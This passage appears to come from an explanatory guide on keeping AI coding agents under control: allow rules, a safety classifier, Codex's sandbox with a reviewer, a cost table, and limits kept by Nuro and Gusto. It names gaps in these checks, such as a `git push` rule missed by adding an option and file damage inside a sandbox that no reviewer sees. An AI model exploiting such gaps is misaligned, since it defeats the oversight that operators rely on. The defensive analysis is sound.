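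Rules that match the text of a command also have gaps. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a rule for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match the same operation with an extra option after `git`. A read-only login, as suggested earlier for untrusted tools, closes this gap. The allow rules in A also need care, because the classifier doesn't review the commands they match. A rule that permits a harmless command may also permit it with a destructive option. Claude Code has a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, even those that match an allow rule.

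Codex combines the two checks at the edge of a sandbox. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox, and the reviewer judges requests to go outside it. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach.

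The sandbox reduces the number of decisions the reviewer can get wrong. But OpenAI's user guide *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. If the sandbox contains the only copy of an important file, the agent can damage it without review.

The earlier office-supplies example shows when a list is still worth having. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of out-of-scope purchases and wrongly blocks 1% of needed ones, at every kind of shop. The monthly costs are then:

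| Permitted shops | List alone | List and classifier | List and classifier, if out-of-scope attempts are 20 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationers only | $550 | $357 | $309.50 |
| All three kinds | $5,000 | $1,010 | $60 |

The narrow list combined with the classifier costs the company least when the agent often attempts out-of-scope purchases. If such attempts are rare, it is better for the company to permit all three kinds of shop and have the classifier check each purchase. A better classifier can justify a wider list even when attempts are frequent. At the original rate of attempts, permitting the marketplace becomes worthwhile once the classifier misses fewer than about 7% of the out-of-scope purchases there.

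These averages don't apply to an attacker who has found a way past the classifier. The classifier no longer reduces the worst loss, but the narrow list in the earlier example still cuts it from $2,000 to $400.

Companies that use auto mode also keep fixed limits around it. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands, including those that delete whole folders. The payroll company Gusto restricts which outside tools its agents can use, and this restriction applies before the classifier evaluates any action. One of its engineers also switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand.
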